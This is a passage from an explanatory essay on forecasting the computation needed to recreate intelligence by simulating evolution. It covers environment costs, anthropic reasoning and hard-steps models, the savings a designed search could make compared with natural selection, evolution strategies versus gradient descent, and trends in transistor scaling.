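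In her report, Cotra wrote that running the AI would probably take more computation than simulating its environment. As she understood it, a program that plays a video game takes roughly as much computation as the game itself, and she expected the programs to grow faster than the games. Other commenters added that much of an animal's environment consists of other animals, whose brains are already in the count. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, on a board that takes almost no computation to simulate. One commenter objected that simple organisms solve hard problems without neurons, for instance with their immune systems, and that a realistic world would have to include this too.

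In comments that Sempere quotes, Misha Yagudin said that an extra 10% of computation for the surroundings would be within the precision of Cotra's model, a tenfold increase would make the estimate a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster. By that standard, Cotra's estimate is acceptable if a Minecraft-like world is enough, but badly wrong if every worm needs its own detailed world. The low end seems more likely for a simulation that people design, since they would have little reason to simulate worms' surroundings in detail. For a faithful repeat of evolution, it is reasonable to allow for several more orders of magnitude.

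### Bodies and the range of possible brains

Jennifer Lin, in a review of Cotra's report that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, listed two things besides a complex environment that a repeat of evolution would need. One is a way to connect the brains to that environment, which means simulating at least the parts of the body that sense and act. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin did not expect the technology to be an obstacle, but thought that the environment and the bodies could take up a significant share of the computation.

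The other is a space of designs to search. A brain count measures the computing needed to run the brains that evolved. Using it as an estimate means assuming that the simulated genes could produce the same variety. Lin thought that evolution could explore a much wider range of designs than the AI methods of 2020, in ways that researchers could not yet specify. Brains have tangled networks in which signals travel backwards as well as forwards. Their cells follow more complicated rules than artificial neurons do, and their wiring changes over an animal's life. If the programmers' scheme leaves out the designs that lead to intelligence, the search can't find them, however much computing it uses.

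Lin suggested measuring the size of the space of possible designs and calculating how much computation various search methods would need to cover it. Trying every design would set an upper limit too high to be useful, because just 300 yes-or-no choices allow 2 × 10^90 designs. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have ever lived. That is too few for evolution to have worked by trying everything, so small changes must often have led to useful designs.

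Baum argued that evolution had to build that space as well. He thought the way genomes are organised is itself a valuable representation for evolutionary search, and that some of this organisation developed before nervous systems did. This is a problem for estimates that start with the first neurons, because they assume the programmers already have a good genetic code for brains. Nobody has estimated how much computing it would take to find one. It might take none, if biologists can copy enough from real genomes, or it might take a large search of its own.

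### Why success on Earth proves so little

Everything so far assumes that simulating one planet's worth of evolution is enough to produce intelligence. Earth's success cannot confirm this because of a selection effect. However rarely evolution produces intelligence, intelligent observers will always find that it did so on their own planet.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person can learn from the fact that she exists. Shulman and Bostrom compare two answers using a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. Someone wakes up, reasons about how the coin landed, and then learns that her room is one of the first ten.

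Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random pick from all the people who exist. Before she learns her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Once she learns that her number is low, heads is a hundred times more likely, because everyone has a low number if the coin landed heads but only one person in a hundred does if it landed tails. The self-indication assumption adds that she should favour possibilities in which more people exist. She therefore starts out thinking that tails is a hundred times more likely, and learning her room number makes the odds even.

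The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about evolution. Suppose that intelligence arises either on most planets with life (the easy case) or on one in 10^1000 (the hard case). If a person treats herself as a random sample from all evolved intelligent beings, her existence is no evidence for either case, since all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. Under self-indication, her existence favours the easy case by about 10^1000 to one, because that case contains that many more people like her. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, she should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

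Self-indication does not imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and if it were common nearby, someone might have colonised the Earth before we evolved. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, so self-indication would rule out only extreme bad luck.

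Many people reject the self-indication assumption because it implies that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many people like her must become certain that she lives in one, without any astronomical evidence. That is a good reason not to rest the case for easy evolution on self-indication alone, and to look for evidence that doesn't depend on it.

### Animals that became clever separately

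The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence and whatever it required evolved at least once among our ancestors. Abilities that evolved repeatedly, including in other branches of the tree of life, are therefore evidence about how hard such abilities are to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive rivals about where they have stored food. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. These abilities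 probably would not have evolved so often if getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's took extraordinary luck.

The evidence is weaker for the start and end of that stretch. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom count nervous systems among the features that evolved only once. The ancestor may also have had an obscure genetic advantage that made later brains possible, just as it had the light-sensitive proteins that all eyes use. Crows and elephants may have shared more recent luck too, since birds and mammals both spread after the asteroid impact that killed the large dinosaurs.

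No animal outside the human family has reached human-level intelligence. The brains of crows or octopuses might work in a way that cannot be extended much further, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without being close to general intelligence. But the first species to reach this level may usually prevent a second, even if other species' brains could have evolved further. Humans took over the role of dominant tool-user and have driven many species to extinction.

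### What the timing of evolution shows

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the age of the Earth is evidence that intelligence is rare. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, and the brightening Sun will make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion. Biology and the ageing of stars are largely unrelated, so it would be a coincidence if evolution typically took about as long to produce intelligence as a planet stays habitable. If it typically took much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that it typically takes much longer, and that intelligence appears only on the few planets where it happens to evolve before they become uninhabitable.

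Such a planet has to get through one or more hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than the planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom quote a lock-picking example that the economist Robin Hanson used to illustrate how these steps would look to the survivors. A burglar has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Burglars almost always fail, but in the rare successes the three hardest locks each take about the same time, usually 0.2 to 0.3 hours. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take about that long in a successful attempt. The time left over is also about as long as one hard lock takes.

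The timing therefore gives an idea of how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were. If a planet stays habitable for L years and intelligence requires n hard steps, the chance that a successful planet finishes within the first t years is (t/L)^n. With 4.5 of 5.6 billion years gone, seven hard steps give about a 21% chance of finishing as early as we did, twenty give about 1%, and hundreds give a chance close to zero. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) raised his estimate from one or two steps because climate models had shortened estimates of how long the Earth will remain habitable.

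In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) used a statistical model to infer from the record how difficult four transitions were: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They assumed almost nothing about how long each takes on average, giving equal weight to every order of magnitude from a rapid bacterial generation to 10^10 billion years. They then updated on the fossil dates and corrected for the selection effect. Their probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence fell from 18% to 0.03%, and their probability that the chance is below one in 10^24 rose from 29% to 89%.

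The result is so pessimistic because the dates count strongly against very quick transitions, but once a transition is slow enough, making it slower still does not make the dates any less likely. The result therefore depends on how slow the starting assumptions allow transitions to be. For three transitions, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to assume that none takes more than about 6 billion years on average to get an even chance that the odds are better than 10%. This is the kind of limit they considered unrealistically tight. Adopting the self-indication assumption would undermine their conclusion, because it strongly favours transitions quick enough to lead reliably to intelligence. Finding a second independent origin for one transition would show only that this transition is not exceptionally rare. Their model still suggests that intelligence is rare even if life starts easily.

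In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), the earth scientists and astronomers Mills, Macalady and colleagues dispute the inference that a transition was improbable because it happened once. They propose that there may have been no hard steps at all. Some transitions may have happened several times, with only one line of descendants surviving. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* turned a captured bacterium into a light-harvesting organ about 100 million years ago, something biologists had long thought happened only once, in the ancestors of algae and plants. Only three such amoeba species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would recognise their fossils as a second case. In other transitions, the first lineage to succeed may have taken all the available space or changed the planet so much that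 no other lineage could follow.

Mills and colleagues attribute humans' late arrival to low oxygen levels. They estimate from the highest permanent settlements that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago. On this view, the Earth has been fit for humans for only the last 9% of its history, and we appeared fairly soon after it became possible. Programmers could skip the wait in a simulation by setting the oxygen level themselves.

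Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea, in which intelligence had to wait for land vertebrates, and land vertebrates had to wait for enough oxygen. Quick transitions became much more plausible, but over 60% of the probability stayed on odds worse than one in 10^12. That result still depends on how much initial weight the model gives to enormous waiting times. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they accept that the rise of oxygen could have been luck. They suggest looking at the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets, where oxygen should be common if they are right. The fossil record fits both accounts, so until someone makes those observations, a forecaster cannot rule out either good luck or bad.

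### Converting luck into computation

If only one planet in 10^20 produces intelligence, a programmer could simulate 10^20 planets, which would add twenty orders of magnitude to the requirement. Ege Erdil, whose energy estimate produced the figure of 10^45 FLOP, realised that running one planet for longer could take far less. When a planet has too little time for its hard steps, doubling the time roughly doubles the chance of completing each one. With N steps, the chance of completing them all rises by a factor of 2^N. In general it grows as the time to the power N, so making success 10^20 times more likely takes 10^(20/N) times as long:

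**extra orders of magnitude ≈ 20 ÷ N**

Ten hard steps add only two orders of magnitude to the computing needed, because a run 100 times longer makes each step 100 times as likely and all ten together 10^20 times as likely. Six steps add a little over three orders of magnitude, three add almost seven, and a single step adds the full twenty. Erdil took his inputs from Hanson's model of civilisations that expand through space. The model implies roughly one such civilisation for every 10^20 planets, and its central estimate is about six hard steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil concluded luck adds at most about six orders of magnitude.

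The formula assumes that all the steps are equally hard. Suppose there are two steps, each with a one in 10^10 chance of happening on a given planet. A run 10^10 times longer is then enough for both. If the chances are instead one in 10 and one in 10^19, the overall odds are the same, but the run has to be 10^19 times longer to get past the harder step. Dividing by N therefore gives the smallest correction for a given number of steps and given overall odds. Hanson's locks show that we can't tell from the timing of evolution whether the steps were equally hard.

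A longer run also helps only if the simulated planet can still produce human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom describe a possible dead end in which the first nervous systems to evolve happen to be a kind that cannot evolve into human-level brains, but spread so widely that no better kind can emerge. The programmer would have to notice the problem and start again, and if most planets ended up this way, the number of restarts would multiply the computation needed.

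Erdil himself worried about the figure of 10^20, because in an infinite universe intelligence will evolve somewhere, however unlikely it is. The people there, like us, cannot tell from their existence whether the odds were one in 10^20 or one in 10^1000. At one in 10^1000, ten equally hard steps would add a hundred orders of magnitude, so dividing by N makes the correction smaller but doesn't limit it. A limit has to come from another source, such as Hanson's model, the self-indication assumption or a biological argument that the steps were not so hard.

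The best biological argument that luck adds little to the computation needed is that a simulation can skip most of the hard steps in evolution. The estimates of 10^41 and 3 × 10^44 FLOP start with nervous systems, so they don't depend on how unlikely the origin of life, complex cells or sex was. Five hard steps would be about 900 million years apart on average, and nervous systems have existed for only about 600 million years, so the simulated period probably contains one hard step or none, and if it contains none, luck doesn't raise the estimates.

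Erdil suspected this, reasoning that the abilities that matter for general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years, which is too short a time for a hard step. But that depends on when the wait for the step began. If only an ape could have taken the last step towards human intelligence, the wait was short and the step was probably not hard. If many animals had been capable of it for hundreds of millions of years and only one took it, the step could have been very hard even though it was recent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude more cautiously that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

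If there was such a step, it is four orders of magnitude too slow in the five-step version of Erdil's calculation, and a run 10,000 times longer would cover it. Under the looser assumptions of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, its expected waiting time could be up to 10^10 billion years, which would add about ten orders of magnitude. An allowance of zero to six orders of magnitude for luck is therefore defensible. Zero is the natural choice for anyone persuaded by Mills and colleagues or by the intelligence of crows and octopuses. The range depends on a judgement about what kinds of bad luck are plausible, and the evolutionary record does not rule out a much larger number.

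## What a designed search could save

A better search procedure narrows the compute gap, which simulated surroundings and bad luck widen. Shulman and Bostrom thought that the evolutionary argument depended crucially on how much computation a clever search could save. They thought it might need to save as much as thirty orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between the fastest supercomputer of 2012 and the top of their range. They argued that natural selection is a wasteful way to look for intelligence and that an engineer could avoid much of the waste quite easily.

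### Where natural selection wastes effort

An engineer could score simulated creatures on intelligence alone, whereas natural selection favours any trait that leads to more descendants, and intelligence is only one of many that can. Much of natural selection acts on traits used in contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites, in which each side keeps evolving to counter the other. A larger brain also uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so a cleverer animal may leave fewer offspring.

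In animal breeding, selecting on one trait changes a second trait roughly in proportion to their correlation. By this rule, if cleverness has a correlation of 0.1 with number of offspring, equally strong selection on a perfect test of cleverness would improve it ten times as fast as selection on number of offspring would, saving about one order of magnitude. With a correlation of 0.01, the saving would be about two orders.

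Early deaths are another source of waste. Shulman and Bostrom point out that in a very deadly environment, an animal has little time to benefit from what it learns, so learning ability is worth less. Simulating animals that die for reasons unrelated to ability also uses computation without providing information about their design. But the estimates of evolution's computation count the neurons alive at each moment, and an animal that dies in its first hour adds very little to them. Eliminating this waste would save one order of magnitude only if nine-tenths of all neural activity took place in animals whose fate depended on chance.

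Some mutations kill every animal that carries them, yet they keep occurring, because evolution has no record of past failures. A program could keep one and skip those tests. Ruling out half of all tests in advance would halve the computation, and ruling out 90% would cut it to a tenth. The real saving is probably smaller, since many lethal mutations kill an embryo before its brain has developed much activity to simulate. Natural selection also makes no use of similarities between mutations. After a thousand harmful changes to one gene, a program could predict that the next one will be harmful too and try another gene. That could save far more, because it applies to variants the program has never tested.

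Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a much better design exists further away. Suppose only the last two digits are still wrong in the game of guessing a twenty-digit number. If each correct digit raises the score, the program needs about 300 more tests. If the score rises only when both are correct, the program has to change both at once, and each test has a 1 in 19,000 chance of picking the right two digits and the right values. With five digits still wrong, the program needs about 460 tests if each correct digit raises the score, but each test has only about a 1 in 1.6 billion chance if all five must be correct. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers who notice a stuck population could make it explore more widely, or could set a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests.

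In Avida, short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. A 2003 Avida experiment provides some evidence that rewarding simpler steps helps evolution reach a complex result. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues ran 50 populations of 3,600 programs each and rewarded programs for performing any of nine logical operations. The hardest operation, which checks whether two numbers match bit by bit, evolved in 23 of the populations. When the researchers ran another 50 populations and rewarded only that operation, none evolved it.

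Nothing close to general intelligence has evolved in Avida, or in Thomas Ray's earlier system Tierra, where self-copying programs evolved parasites that used other programs' copying instructions. This is only weak evidence against the evolutionary argument, because the experiments were tiny. Each population in the 2003 experiment executed roughly 10^10 instructions, about thirty orders of magnitude fewer than the lowest of the main estimates for evolution.

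The last inefficiency is that natural selection tests an animal over its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom thought an adequate test could take far less computation than simulating everything a brain does in a lifetime. Replacing a twenty-year life (about 6 × 10^8 seconds) with a one-hour examination (3,600 seconds) would save five orders of magnitude. However, a newborn would fail the examination. Unless the programmers can test how well a brain learns before it has learned very much, they also have to simulate a childhood, which eliminates most of the saving.

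### Five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude

Shulman and Bostrom expected these savings to reduce the computation required by many orders of magnitude, but they found no basis for even a rough estimate and wrote that the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Starting from the 3 × 10^44 FLOP for simple neurons, that would leave 3 × 10^39, 3 × 10^34 or 3 × 10^19 FLOP. At the rate of progress they used, the difference between the smallest and largest saving equals 134 years of Moore's law.

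They were building on Shane Legg and Eric Baum, whose views had different implications. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, accepted in 2008 that the whole of evolution's computation was far out of reach. He still expected people to repeat its progress much faster and with much less computing, partly because nervous systems are so recent and partly because engineers could select for intelligence directly. Legg also noted that faster computers can search through more programs, and that because they can run less efficient ones, more of the programs they search would count as a success. Baum held that evolution had already developed a valuable genetic code before the first neurons. If so, an engineer without an equally good code might save less.

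The saving is hard to estimate because its largest parts depend on unknown facts about intelligence. In the digit game, partial credit saves a factor of about 60 when two digits have to change together and over three million when five do. Nobody knows how often the evolution of brains required such jumps, or whether a series of tests could have broken them into smaller steps. The savings also overlap. Scoring creatures with a short examination already removes parasites and random deaths, so those savings shouldn't be counted again. In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt collected criticisms of Cotra's estimate and listed the inefficiency of evolutionary algorithms as a reason to lower it, but they had no figure for how much.

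### How much information selection can add

Information theory offers a rough way to judge how much a designed search could improve on evolution. One bit is the information needed to halve a set of possibilities. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with sixteen children, of whom only two reproduce. Going from sixteen to two takes three halvings, so the selection pressure is three bits per generation.

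The physicist David MacKay worked out how much information a population can gain from this kind of selection. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. If mutation is the only source of variation, the whole population gains at most about one bit per generation. If the population reproduces sexually, it can gain on the order of √G bits. Shuffling the genes of two parents is like tossing many coins, and the number of heads in G tosses typically varies by an amount proportional to √G. The children's fitness varies by a similar amount, so keeping the better half raises the average by on the order of √G. With 10^8 positions, sex raises the limit from about one bit per generation to about 10,000.

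Robert Worden, who in 1995 had derived a limit of a small fraction of a bit per generation, objected that the effects of genes on fitness do not add up like this in real organisms. A version of one gene may be useful only alongside particular versions of others, and sex breaks up such combinations. If he is right, MacKay's estimate of √G is too high for anything as intricate as a brain.

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit. A population of N individuals gains at most N × C bits per generation, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequally the individuals reproduce, and equals one bit if the fitter half has all the offspring. Populations get close to this limit only when selection on each gene is weak. If selection is so strong that a gene takes over in a single generation, the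 gain is only one bit for each unit of C, however large the population. Hledík and colleagues explain that Worden's limit was much stricter because he ignored the role of chance in determining which genes spread. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals with 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits of information under selection so weak that C was 0.0012.

In a computer, N is also the number of tests in each generation, so when half of the variants reproduce, the limit is one or two bits per test. The digit game gains about a tenth of a bit per test, since it finds a 66-bit number in roughly 700 tests. In MacKay's model without sex, a population of a million gains about one bit from a million tests. A search that gained as much information as possible from each test could therefore need far fewer tests, at least in theory.

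A rough estimate of the computing such a search would need starts with the human genome, which can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits. Hledík and colleagues think selection has probably put far fewer into it. At one bit per test, the search would take 6 × 10^9 tests. If each test runs a human-sized brain at 10^15 FLOP/s for twenty years, the total is about 4 × 10^33 FLOP, which is seven orders of magnitude below Cotra's 10^41 and eleven below the simple-neuron figure. No known method gets close to one bit per test on a problem like this, and a genome only works inside a cell that can read it, so the calculation shows only how much a search could save in principle. If the design needed a hundredth as many bits and each test took an hour, the saving over the simple-neuron figure would be eighteen orders of magnitude, still well short of 25.

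### Random changes compared with gradients

Most modern AI systems learn by a method that natural selection cannot use. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and engineers usually train it by gradient descent. They measure the network's error, use backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect that error, and adjust all the parameters at once to reduce it. Backpropagation takes about twice as much computing as running the network, so one step of gradient descent takes about as much as three runs, however many parameters the network has.

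Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued against Cotra's evolution anchor that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary search, and that AI systems can skip large parts of evolution because their designers can build in human knowledge. Cotra had given the anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast, and Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hobbhahn reduced this to 3%. He did not estimate how many orders of magnitude less computation gradient descent needs.

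Suppose a network has n parameters and its error is the squared distance between their current values and the best ones. A random-perturbation search picks a random direction, tests it and moves along it as far as the error keeps falling. When n is large, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the best one, and each try removes on average only 1/n of the remaining error. After n tries, about 63% of the error is gone, whereas a single gradient step of the right length removes all of it. With a billion parameters, random search therefore needs about a billion runs to do most of what gradient descent does with the equivalent of three runs, a difference of 8.5 orders of magnitude.

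This is the worst case, because every parameter matters equally. Suppose instead that the error depends on only 30 combinations of the parameters. Each try then removes 1/30 of the remaining error, so 30 tries remove most of it, even with a billion parameters. In this case, gradient descent reduces the computation needed by a factor of only about ten. The number of combinations that matter, here 30, is called the effective dimension of the problem.

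For natural selection, the relevant n is the size of the genome, not the number of synapses in a brain. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters, so in the worst case gradient descent would save about nine orders of magnitude. But many letters have little or no effect, so the effective n is smaller. Gradient descent also needs an error that changes smoothly as the parameters change, whereas a letter of DNA is either changed or not, and an animal either survives or doesn't. Engineers who use gradient descent have to replace survival with a smoother goal, such as predicting the next word of a text. This is a different problem from the one evolution solved, and they hope that solving it also leads to intelligence.

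### Evolution strategies on large networks

Researchers have tested random perturbation on real networks, using a family of evolutionary algorithms called evolution strategies. In each round, the program makes N copies of a network with parameters θ and adds a different set of small random numbers, ε, to each copy. It gives each copy a score, R, and then moves the original network towards the changes that scored well:

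**new θ = old θ + α × average of (R × ε)**

Here α sets the step size. As *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains, this method approximates a gradient without backpropagation, and its tests are easy to run in parallel.

Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied evolution strategies to deep neural networks in 2017. On simulated robots and Atari games, the method did about as well as reinforcement learning, the standard way to train a program through rewards. It needed three to ten times as much game data to match one leading reinforcement learning method on most of the games, but used less computation for each piece of data. For years afterwards, researchers used evolution strategies only on networks with up to a few million parameters, partly because of discouraging theoretical results such as a 2019 analysis by Anirudh Vemula and colleagues, which found that the difficulty of searching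 through parameters grows with the square of their number.

It was therefore surprising when Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the method to adjust every parameter of language models with up to eight billion parameters, testing only 30 variants in each round. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with a given set of numbers. They compared the results with those of two standard reinforcement learning methods, whose settings they tuned separately for each model, while using the same settings for evolution strategies throughout. The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the models solved.

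| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

If all eight billion parameters had mattered equally, 30 random variants would have given almost no indication of the right direction, so the effective dimension must have been far lower. This is probably because the models had already learned language and arithmetic by gradient descent on huge amounts of text, and needed only a small adjustment to do well at Countdown. The experiment also compares evolution strategies with reinforcement learning, which gets little information when the only reward comes at the end of an answer. The result is therefore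 not evidence that random search can compete with gradient descent at training a network from scratch.

The best evidence for that is from Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. They built the random changes out of much smaller matrices, so that a chip could test many variants together. At large population sizes, this made training a billion-parameter model about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies. They then trained a small language model from scratch with as many as 1,048,576 variants per update, whereas Salimans's team had used at most 1,440. The model's prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, slightly lower than the 3.58 of a network trained by backpropagation.

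This result doesn't show that evolution strategies are as efficient as gradient descent. The two networks had different designs, the backpropagation one used only the most basic form of gradient descent, and both performed poorly compared with modern language models, which get below one bit per byte. Testing a million variants also takes about a million runs for each update. Sarkar and colleagues report that training from scratch needs large populations and that methods with a single random change per update are unsuitable for it, as the worked example predicts if an untrained network has a much higher effective dimension than a trained one. They also proved that in very large networks, with small enough random changes, the update converges on the gradient, so the whole population is used to estimate what backpropagation calculates directly.

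Evolution strategies do have an advantage where backpropagation cannot be used. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used them to train a model to judge whether it knows an answer. The score depends on comparing the model's answer with its judgement, which are separate responses, and ordinary backpropagation cannot calculate a gradient across both. A test of intelligence in a simulated world would often have the same problem, so an evolutionary simulation might not be able to use gradients.

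### When a language model proposes the changes

Another way to improve evolutionary search is to choose better changes to try. A random change to one character of a computer program usually breaks it. AlphaEvolve gets its changes from a language model trained on a great deal of working code, and most of them are at least sensible. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls such models "domain-knowledgeable" mutation operators. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) notes that earlier systems of this kind evolved single short functions, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve whole collections of files and has improved on long-standing results in problems such as matrix multiplication.

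For most of the problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for the answer, rather than looking for the answer directly. Each call to the language model takes a lot of computation, but the resulting search program can then try huge numbers of candidates with little computation per candidate. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a similar system on the combinatorics problem of how many ones a table of zeros and ones can contain without forming certain forbidden patterns.

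The savings from these systems should not be subtracted from the computation needed to repeat evolution. The Zarankiewicz project used language models that could already code and reason, and did not train them on the problem. Those models learned from text written by people, whose intelligence is what an evolutionary simulation is supposed to produce. A rerun of evolution would start without people or their text, so it would have no language model to suggest good mutations.

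People also do much of the preparation. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a programmer first supplies expert instructions, a working program to start from and an evaluator that scores the results. *AgentDiscover* (2026) notes that the language model in such systems only proposes candidates, within a search procedure that people designed. *AgentDiscover* instead lets an AI agent run the search, which makes the process even less like blind evolution.

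Someone who wants to build AI today can use language models to get these savings. But the savings support the argument from problem difficulty, not the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which is supposed to work without any good ideas about intelligence. AlphaEvolve also needs a quick, automatic way to score each program, and nobody has one for general intelligence.

### How much to subtract

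No experiment has measured the saving directly, because nobody has run natural selection and a designed search on the same large problem. Avida shows that rewarding intermediate steps can make the difference between success and failure, but its target was a logical operation that people already knew how to break into steps. The language model experiments show that a few dozen variants per round can be enough, but only after gradient descent has done most of the training. It is still conjecture that a similar series of steps leads to general intelligence and that a short test could measure progress along it.

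Scoring creatures on ability alone and cutting out wasted lives could plausibly save a few orders of magnitude, and neither requires a new discovery about intelligence. A search could save about ten orders of magnitude if it learned nearly one bit from each test, but no one has shown how to do that for brains. Saving 25 orders is hard to believe with present methods. It would reduce the simple-neuron estimate to 3 × 10^19 FLOP, which one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, can do in roughly eight hours. Researchers who could save that much could already evolve human-level intelligence that quickly, unless simulating the surroundings and allowing for evolution's luck add a great deal to the requirement.

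## How transistor scaling works and what it has delivered

Better hardware will have to close much of the compute gap unless a designed search can save far more computation than anyone has yet shown. How long that takes depends on the denominator of the gap formula, which is the number of orders of magnitude that computing gains each year. Moore's law, from which most people take that rate, began as a statement about the number of parts on a chip, and a chip with more parts doesn't always provide more computation for the same money.

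### What Moore predicted

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Moore (1965) explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the chip. The number of components that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965, and it had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975, based on a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970.

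Ten years later the forecast had come true. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, attributed a roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 to three factors. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made room for 32 times as many components in the same area. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, such as using space that earlier designs had wasted on isolating components from one another. Larger chips and finer lines alone had provided a doubling every 21 months. He thought cleverness could supply at most another factor of four, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

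Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* attributes the slowdown to a shift from memory chips to processors, whose circuits are less dense, but Moore's paper attributes it to the loss of further gains from clever design. The eighteen-month figure that people often attribute to Moore comes from another Intel executive, David House, who was talking about chip performance. Carver Mead of Caltech called the trend a law, and manufacturers began to treat it as a schedule they had to meet. Mollick (2006) found it curious that people described the law as the industry's "only stable ruler" when Moore had halved the rate after ten years.

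### Four trends with one name

Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years "with minimal rise in cost". This definition combines two trends, transistors per chip and cost per transistor. People also use the term for two other trends, the energy needed for each operation and the amount of computation a dollar buys.

The number of transistors per chip has closely followed the two-year doubling. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives 3,500 transistors for the best chip of 1972 and 114 billion for the best chip of 2022, which is 25 doublings in 50 years. The second figure matches Apple's M1 Ultra, which is two chips joined in one package. Counting only one of them lengthens the doubling time to 2.1 years.

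Transistor density has grown more slowly than the number of transistors per chip because chips have also become larger. IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors* reported in 2020 that the length and width of a transistor had each shrunk by a factor of roughly 1,000 since 1971. That implies a millionfold increase in density, or a doubling every two and a half years. The most advanced smartphone processors then had about 100 million transistors per square millimetre.

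Cost per transistor seems to have stopped falling more than a decade ago. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops 3D chips, argued in 2014 that the decline had ended with the 28-nanometre generation, and Google's Milind Shah confirmed this at a 2023 conference. Until then, each generation had cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%. If density doubles, the cost per transistor falls by that much when each square millimetre of chip costs 1.4 times as much as before, and it doesn't fall at all when each square millimetre costs twice as much.

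Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* dates the turning point to 2012, when the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production at 28 nanometres, and reports that Shah's analysis shows a slight worsening since then. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, from the consultancy Creative Strategies, describes costs as nearly flat for years and now rising at TSMC's newest generations, N2 and A16. Or-Bach has a commercial interest in alternatives to shrinking transistors, but Google buys chips and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

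Energy efficiency is still improving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that leading AI chips perform about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago.

| Trend | Measured change | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 3,500 to 114 billion, 1972 to 2022 | 6.7 years |
| Transistor density | About a millionfold, 1971 to 2020 | 8 years |
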